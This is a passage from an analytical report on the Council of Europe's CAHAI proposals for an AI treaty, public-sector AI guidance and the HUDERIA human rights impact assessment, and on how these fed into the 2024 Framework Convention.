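Suppose a city wants to scan every face at its main railway station, and an assessment finds an unacceptable risk of mass surveillance. The authorities would still have to ask whether a narrower system that searches only for a missing child on a judge's order would reduce the risk as effectively as a ban. This requirement protects useful applications from hasty bans, but it also gives opponents of a ban several points to contest. CAHAI did not make clear whether the parties would decide on bans together or separately.

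The safeguards for individuals are more definite. They would apply wherever an AI system takes or informs a decision that affects someone's legal rights or other significant interests:

- a right to an effective remedy before a national authority;
- a right to know that an AI system is part of the decision-making;
- a right to choose contact with a human, in addition to or instead of the system;
- a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system.

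In the public sector, people would also have a mandatory right to human review, unless overriding legitimate grounds excluded it. These protections would close the gap that the feasibility study had found in Convention 108+, because they also cover decisions that AI informs but does not make. National law could make necessary and proportionate exceptions to the safeguards.

CAHAI also wanted protection for whistle-blowers who report dangerous AI systems. For enforcement, it asked the drafters to consider independent national supervisory authorities with enough staff and money. A committee of the parties would support the treaty internationally, and states would assist each other and exchange data.

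### Guidance for public authorities

The CAHAI-PDG worked in parallel on how public bodies should use AI. In March, its sub-working group produced a first draft, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector* (2021). The draft was visibly unfinished. It cited Wikipedia for its definition of robotics and still contained a drafter's reminder to mention micro-targeting. Recommendations were scattered among chapters on data, procurement, jobs, bias, explainability and elections.

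The version of 21 May, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2021), is much clearer. It follows a system through design, procurement, development and deployment, and has a further part on education. It covers only public bodies and companies exercising public power, and leaves out the long passages on political micro-targeting.

They also added examples from member states. Prisons in German-speaking Switzerland used a tool that automatically sorted inmates by their presumed risk of escape and reoffending, to show whose cases needed a closer look. The German migration office used software to estimate how closely an asylum seeker's speech matched a dialect. In an Irish pilot, models predicted which property owners would appeal against a new valuation. The predictions were right in 80 to 90% of cases on data from two earlier rounds, but in only about 35% on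 data from 2019, so the valuation office concluded that it had to retrain the models.

The drafters judged most of these applications neutral or potentially positive for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The evidence for this judgement is thin because, as they noted, the examples came without information about possible risks. The Irish case is more useful because it shows why a good test result before deployment is not enough.

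The advice is that an authority should first ask whether AI suits the problem, then write down the assumptions behind the design and involve the people who will use the system. An authority that buys a system remains accountable to the public, whatever its contract with the supplier says. Developers should keep records and test for unequal effects on different groups. After deployment, the authority should arrange regular audits, collect feedback and let people deal with a human instead.

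Teves and Turbék (2021), in *Progress Report*, asked the July plenary whether delegations supported this approach and wanted to add anything. At that point the CAHAI-PDG was working towards a non-binding instrument. In chapter XIII of the elements paper, CAHAI left open whether the rules would be binding and condensed 26 pages of guidance into about two. Most of the advice survived, but three of the firmer recommendations did not:

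- Authorities should not buy from suppliers that refuse to waive trade secrets where these obstruct a human rights impact assessment.
- In principle, governments should not use algorithms that are too complex to explain.
- For particularly risky applications, a court or independent body might have to give permission in advance.

The March version of the proposal for public registers covered high-risk systems and included details of the training data, the developers and the results of impact assessments. The May version extended the registers to public-sector systems generally but required only basic information, such as purpose, technique or type of data. The elements paper keeps the wide coverage and restores some of the detail, including the companies or agencies involved and the result of the impact assessment. Such registers would help journalists and researchers find out which systems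 exist, something that is otherwise difficult even for parliaments.

### What the Framework Convention kept

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty. The Council's member states, 11 non-member states and the EU took part, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The table compares the Framework Convention with the elements paper.

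| Subject | Elements paper (2021) | Framework Convention (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Private actors | Covered in the same way as public ones | Fully covered only when they act for public authorities; each state chooses how to address the rest |
| National security | Left for further discussion | States need not apply the treaty, but their activities must respect international law |
| Research | Free within limits; a ban possible in extreme cases | Outside the treaty until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
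| Bans | Possible under a common risk classification | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban or moratorium |
| Remedies | Right to a remedy against decisions that AI takes or informs | Effective remedies for human rights violations, as far as a state's international obligations require them |
| Human review and contact | Right to review in the public sector; right to choose a human | No express right to either; states "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI |
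| Whistle-blowers | Protection | No provision |
| Civil liability | Possible common approach | General duty of accountability, no common liability rules |
| Oversight | National authorities and a committee of the parties | Independent national mechanisms, a Conference of the Parties and regular reports |

The treaty kept the proposals on oversight most fully, though it lets states choose the type of oversight body. The principles also remained largely intact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists seven, including human dignity, transparency and oversight, and accountability. Article 2 of the treaty, as published by the Council of the European Union, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition closely follows the OECD's, as the CAHAI-LFG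 had suggested in 2021, but the treaty omits the other five proposed definitions.

The treaty's rules on bans are weaker than CAHAI's proposals. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, because CAHAI never proposed a fixed list of prohibited systems. The main change is that each state decides which uses it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so two parties can reach opposite conclusions about the same use. The loss of the right to human review matters more to individuals. The treaty requires states to give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and to offer procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects their rights, but it does not specify that a person must review the case.

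The final treaty does not cover in any detail the subjects that CAHAI had set aside for sectoral texts. An early negotiating draft, which Digital Policy Alert published, envisaged further instruments for specific sectors. The final preamble also allows for supplementary instruments but does not require anyone to write them.

### The dispute over private companies

CAHAI had wanted the same rules for public and private actors. Under Article 3 of the Framework Convention, a state must address the risks from private companies but can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

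Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. Press reports in January 2024 described the United States, an observer state, as the main advocate of limiting the treaty to public authorities, while the European Commission wanted to include companies. The compromise let both sides sign. The condition on remedies probably has a similar origin, since non-European states are not bound by the ECHR and would not have wanted to accept its requirements indirectly.

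The EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, already regulates companies. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Act fully harmonises the rules it covers, so the EU could hardly accept a treaty that contradicted those rules. The Act also excludes national security and systems built solely for research, so the treaty's similar exceptions suited the EU. This overlap does not prove that the Act led to the exceptions, because governments tend to resist international rules on national security anyway.

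Critics focused on how the draft treaty treated private companies. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. It approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but regretted its imbalance on this point, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. It also called on member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* warned of a potentially significant loophole.

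The negotiators' position, set out in the Council of Europe's explanatory report, is that the treaty aims to ensure that both public and private actors comply with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a fair answer to the claim that the treaty ignores companies, but not to the complaint about unequal treatment, because "appropriate measures" sets no clear minimum. The size of the loophole will depend on the declarations.

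As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only three declarations on private actors. Norway undertook to apply the principles and obligations to them, and the EU undertook to do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed without a declaration and can still make one when they ratify.

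The same database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, to enter into force. The EU is not a Council member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

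## Designing a human rights impact assessment for AI systems

A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a project could harm people's rights, and how badly. A mining company might carry one out before opening a pit, to find out how the mine would affect its workers, the local water supply and the families living on the land. The practice grew out of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Both expect companies to practise "human rights due diligence", a continuous process in which a company adopts a policy, looks for harm, prevents or stops it, checks the results, reports on them and offers a remedy to people it has harmed. Companies use the impact assessment to look for harm, and its findings can later support a claim for a remedy.

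The feasibility study had included human rights impact assessments among its compliance mechanisms. In January 2021 the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG) decided to develop a method and a practical model for AI systems. Existing tools were each incomplete. General assessments suited factories and supply chains in particular places, whereas one AI system can affect people all over the world. Canada had a compulsory questionnaire for automated decisions in government, with 48 questions on risks and 33 on ways to reduce them. But most AI tools mixed human rights with broader ethical considerations, and left out suppliers and complaints procedures. They barely addressed democracy, apart from one general question in a checklist by the European Commission's expert group on AI.

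### Two drafts and three names

Jorge Cerdio, a professor from Mexico, and Martijn Scheltema of the International Bar Association led the sub-group that wrote the drafts. The Council of Europe lists Estonia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Access Now and Facebook among the sub-group's other members.

The Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (11 March 2021) says that its drafters had too little time to develop a complete model and doubted that a completely new one was needed. It proposes guidance on combining existing tools, initially for private companies only. It also says a full assessment should weigh a system's benefits against its possible harms.

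The CAHAI-PDG discussed the text a week later. According to the Council of Europe's meeting report, many delegates thought an impact assessment should mainly find and reduce risks, and the group agreed to cover the benefits elsewhere, notably in its guidance on the public sector. The group also asked for a practical model that public authorities could use.

The Council of Europe's second draft under the same title, dated 21 May 2021, covers both public and private bodies and leaves the authorities to weigh the benefits in a later decision. Footnotes show who contributed what. For example, the Conference of INGOs proposed explainability and accessibility as points to examine, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency proposed the level of automation.

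The drafters mostly called the tool HRDRA in March and HRDRIA in May. By 28 June the CAHAI-PDG's co-chairs, Teves and Turbék, were calling it HUDERIA in their progress report. All three names abbreviate the same words, and the co-chairs gave no reason for the change.

### The method of May 2021

A full assessment takes time and money, so the drafters wanted one only where an initial screening showed a heightened risk to human rights. They left the exact criteria for later but suggested considering the system's scale, how it affects people, and its type or purpose. They gave facial recognition, deepfakes and social networks as examples of uses that might call for a full assessment.

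The assessor then looks at the context, because the same technology can pose different risks in different settings. The drafters described a system that searches financial transactions for signs of money laundering. If a treasury official feeds it ordinary transactions instead, it reveals the business strategies of companies and individuals. The assessor also considers who builds, sells, operates and uses the system, and what stage of its life cycle it has reached.

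The technology itself has eight dimensions that can point to risks:

| Dimension | What the assessor examines | Example or concern in the May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the technology can and cannot do | A system that turns forensic statistics into the chance that a defendant is guilty |
| Reliability | Whether it performs as consistently as its use requires | Small errors are tolerable in translation but not in a self-driving car |
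| Traceability | How people built it, for what purpose, and how it reached a result | Combined neural networks are very costly to trace step by step |
| Explainability | Whether the audience can understand the explanation | A system may be clear to experts but not to the public |
| Data | The sensitivity, amount and diversity of the data | Personal data are riskier than data on greenhouse gases |
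| Automation | How much control people have | A supervisor may trust the machine and stop checking |
| Security | Exposure to hacking and manipulation | Attackers may cause harm that nobody intended |
| Accessibility | Who can use the technology | Groups without digital access fall further behind |

The forensic example is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a DNA profile matches one person in a million and the culprit comes from a region of five million people. About five innocent people there would also match, so without other evidence the chance that a matching suspect is guilty is about one in six. A system that reported near-certain guilt would be wrong even if the laboratory had made no mistake.

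Democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess, because there is no agreed list of things to check. The drafters therefore used "proxy rights", human rights whose violation is a sign of damage to democracy or the rule of law. For democracy they chose private and family life, freedom of thought, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, non-discrimination, and free elections. All six are in the ECHR or its first protocol. For the rule of law they relied on a checklist by the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, from which they took equality before the law, access to independent courts, a fair trial and, again, private life.

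An assessor uses the proxies in four stages:

1. Identify the technology and its possible applications.
2. Choose the relevant rights and divide them into components. Freedom of thought, for instance, includes the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to suffer a penalty for them and not to have them manipulated.
3. Consider how the system could affect each component.
4. Find indicators that show the size of the effect.

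These stages are part of a wider assessment with four main steps. The assessor first identifies the rights at risk, including proxies, and then assesses the impact on them, considering both the technology and the setting in which people use it. The third step is to check governance, such as complaints procedures and the involvement of affected people. Finally, the assessor evaluates whether these or other measures reduce the harm enough, and repeats the exercise when the system or its surroundings change.

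An appendix contains a table that sets nine rights against nine technical aspects. It adds the right to life and the right to property, among others, to the rights already mentioned. The technical aspects overlap with the eight dimensions but also include use outside the intended purpose, clarity about whether AI is in use, and "red flag" uses such as facial recognition and weapons. Most of the 81 cells contain a response, which is usually to involve stakeholders and provide access to a remedy. The entry for red-flag uses that threaten the right to life begins "preferably not allowed at all".

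The grid is less informative than its size suggests. The columns for explainability, transparency and robustness have the same entry for all nine rights. Many other entries apply only if "guiding questions" reveal a heightened risk, and the draft does not contain those questions.

### An illustration: facial recognition at a demonstration

The drafters used facial recognition at demonstrations as an example of a threat to freedom of assembly. To illustrate with invented details, suppose the police want to scan the faces of 50,000 demonstrators to find ten people wanted for violent offences.

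Facial recognition is one of the suggested triggers for a full assessment, so the case proceeds to one. Context matters because the same software would be less worrying at a passport gate, and the police could repurpose it without altering the code, by adding protest organisers to the wanted list.

If the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 1,000 and finds nine of the ten suspects, it produces about 50 false alerts and nine correct ones, so roughly 85% of the alerts are wrong. An officer who trusts the alerts without checking them may detain dozens of innocent people.

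The assessor would choose freedom of assembly as a proxy for democracy, along with private life, expression and non-discrimination. Freedom of assembly includes the right to gather spontaneously. People may stay at home because they fear that the police will record them, even if the software never makes a mistake. A possible indicator is the share of people who would avoid a demonstration with such cameras but attend one without them.

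For governance, the assessor would check whether demonstrators can complain and to whom. The drafters pointed out that people may know who runs a surveillance camera but not who developed the AI behind it. The police could promise to delete all other faces immediately and let a judge approve the list. Such measures would probably reduce wrongful arrests more than they would reduce the fear of being watched, since demonstrators cannot see whether the police have deleted anything.

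The grid would be an unreliable guide in this case. Its row for assembly rates data quality, use outside the intended purpose, and clarity about whether AI is in use as "less important", although all three matter here. The rows for other rights do cover them, so an assessor who chose enough rights at the start would find problems that might be missed by looking only at assembly.

### Can rights stand in for democracy?

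The drafters recognised that small violations of individual rights could correspond to major threats to democracy. Suppose a campaign uses AI to send tailored messages to four million voters and changes the vote of one in 200. The manipulation may be slight for each recipient, but 20,000 votes can decide a close election. An assessment based on how seriously the system affects each person could rate the risk as low.

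The method offers some protection against this, because the right to free elections is on the list of proxies, scale counts towards the severity of a risk, and the assessor can choose indicators for the whole electorate. But an assessor who counts the votes a system changes, or measures the variety of views in a debate, is already examining democracy directly, and the right is then little more than a label for that work.

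Other damage to democracy may not violate any right. The drafters' description of democracy includes a fair distribution of power between the organs of the state and citizens. If AI let a ministry produce regulations faster than parliament could examine them, power would shift without necessarily violating anyone's rights. Rights can also mislead as a proxy because some violations don't harm democracy. For example, a hospital that leaks one patient's file violates the right to private life without weakening democracy.

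According to the Council of Europe's meeting report, the CAHAI-PDG welcomed the proxies on 27 May, but some members doubted whether assessors should also use benchmarks that classify countries by their respect for rights and democracy. A month later, Teves and Turbék asked the plenary for other ways to assess the impact on democracy and the rule of law. In October, the Council of Europe reported, the group agreed that the term "proxies" needed clarification because it could be hard to know which standards apply to democracy.

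CAHAI dropped the term in chapter XII of the elements paper, on the impact assessment. According to the chapter, harm to human rights can indicate harm to democracy or the rule of law "in some situations". Assessors can also consider a system's function in a democratic society, the field in which it operates, and its effect on principles such as legality, judicial independence and the prevention of misuse of power. This is a better account of the problem because it allows for damage without an individual victim. But it is less practical, since CAHAI did not explain how to measure such damage or how much would be too much.

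### Finding risks and stopping systems

The May draft describes the purpose of an assessment in two incompatible ways. Its section on method states that an assessment "just identifies human rights risk" and leaves the consequences to others. Earlier, the draft calls for every assessment to follow a "no-harm pre-emptive principle". If an assessor finds a high risk that nobody can reduce immediately, no public or private body should develop or use the system in that form until effective safeguards exist.

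The choice would affect whether the police in the illustration could use the cameras. If the assessor rated the deterrent effect on demonstrators as a high risk, the police could not use them under the no-harm principle until somebody had found a way to remove that effect. Under the draft's passage on benefits and harms, the authorities could decide that the search for violent offenders justified the cameras, if the interference was necessary and proportionate.

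The drafters took the no-harm principle from guidelines by the Conference of INGOs, while the purely descriptive tool followed established practice in human rights impact assessments. The two could be reconciled if the assessor reported the risk and a separate legal rule determined what happened next. The draft's last part suggests this approach by allowing regulators to ban or restrict systems flagged in an assessment. The no-harm principle would then belong in that legal rule, and the assessment would not need it.

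CAHAI largely chose this solution in chapter XII. It left out the no-harm principle and confirmed that the assessment does not balance good and bad effects. A later stage covers whether safeguards can reduce the risk and whether a legitimate interest justifies the remaining interference. If safeguards are insufficient, "prohibitive measures" may follow "as necessary". The boundary between the assessment and this later stage is still not quite clear, because CAHAI assigned mitigation to the later stage but also made mitigation the last of the assessment's four steps. The change also removed the presumption that a dangerous system must wait.

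### What else changed in chapter XII

CAHAI wanted an initial review of every AI system, and a full assessment only where there were "clear and objective indications" of risk. The result could confirm or change the system's risk class. Assessors would have to consider the likelihood and severity of harm. The factors to examine now included the involvement of vulnerable people, the system's geographic and temporal reach, and whether the harm was reversible.

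The grid disappeared, and so did two of the May draft's demands. One was that assessments go ahead regardless of trade secrets, which would have given assessors more access. The other was that they cover the whole supply chain, including the people who label data or moderate content.

CAHAI also decided that the model should not be legally binding, although 79% of respondents to its consultation had wanted impact assessments in a binding instrument. It still wanted the treaty itself to provide for risk classification, which partly reflected their view. A non-binding model is easier to update when the technology changes, but companies and authorities can ignore it unless national law requires them to use it.

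Some delegations wanted to let each state define the contents of the assessment. The majority of the CAHAI-PDG rejected this in October. The group then approved the chapter unanimously, but Russia told the secretariat after the meeting that it could not accept the text.

### The Turing Institute's proposal and outside criticism

In May the CAHAI-PDG had planned to approve a checklist of questions at its October meeting. Instead, it received a 355-page proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. The secretariat had requested the proposal to advance the group's work. David Leslie, a researcher at the institute and a member of CAHAI's Bureau, presented it as an attempt to put the sub-group's outline into practice.

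The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (HUDERAF) covers an AI project from beginning to end. A team starts by analysing the risks arising from the context and involves the people concerned to an appropriate degree. It then assesses the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and manages and reduces the risks it finds. The last component, assurance, gives others documented reasons to believe that the team has done all this properly. The May draft, by contrast, explained what an assessor should consider but gave little guidance on the order of work or the records to keep.

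The CAHAI-PDG took note of the proposal without adopting it, as the secretariat had always intended. Members drew on it in debating chapter XII and left open whether CAHAI's successor would develop it further. The proposal was probably too long for a group with two days to finish its work, and small companies would also have found it hard to use.

Civil society groups were more worried about who would control the assessments. The research institute Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) addressed a paper to CAHAI, *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*. In a summary of 23 November 2021, ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*, the two organisations argued that no standard process for such assessments was truly accountable. An assessment could make a company look responsible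 without changing what it does. They proposed letting affected communities drive the process.

Chapter XII goes some way towards this. CAHAI wanted more extensive involvement where the impact was more severe or widespread, with particular attention to outsiders whom a system could harm. The recommendations are unlikely to be the source, because the sub-group had already proposed in May to match the extent of involvement to the severity of the risk, and the CAHAI-PDG had approved the chapter six weeks before the summary appeared. CAHAI also did not propose community control. It did not specify who should carry out an assessment, so a company could assess its own product and merely consult the people affected. Audits might expose a poor assessment, but only if a state required them.

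### From chapter XII to the treaty

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) continued the work while negotiating the treaty. In a confidential Council of Europe draft, which the civil liberties organisation Statewatch published online, the CAI's secretariat proposed objective criteria for identifying uses of AI that were likely to pose significant risks. The secretariat wanted a uniform approach across countries but also assumed that domestic authorities were better placed to make the choices involved. This gave the states that had lost the argument in October 2021 part of what they had wanted.

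The CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. This non-binding guidance for public and private bodies has four parts: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a process for involving stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. These correspond closely to the components of the Turing Institute's proposal, so the proposal seems to have shaped the methodology more than the grid of May 2021 did. The Council of Europe traces the methodology back to the CAHAI-PDG and says that group commissioned the institute, but according to the minutes of October 2021, the secretariat did.

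The methodology also keeps several of the sub-group's ideas. It starts from the context, covers a system's whole life cycle and combines human rights standards with technical risk management. More detailed Council of Europe material for the COBRA stage lists risk factors in a system's application, its design and development, and its deployment. It also gives examples of sensitive sectors and of possible concerns for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This gives assessors the kind of concrete prompts that the CAHAI-PDG had hoped to provide with its checklist.

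Article 16 of the Framework Convention is the binding counterpart. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable the effects are. They must also apply repeatedly over the system's life cycle and include monitoring and documentation. Parties must also consider the views of stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at stake, and require testing of systems before their first use and after significant changes, but both requirements apply only "where appropriate".

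The 2021 division between a binding duty and a voluntary method therefore remains. A state can use HUDERIA to meet its obligations under Article 16, adapt it or choose a different method. The treaty was not yet in force in late October 2026, so it did not oblige any state to carry out assessments. Police who wanted to scan a demonstration had to use HUDERIA only if their own government required it.
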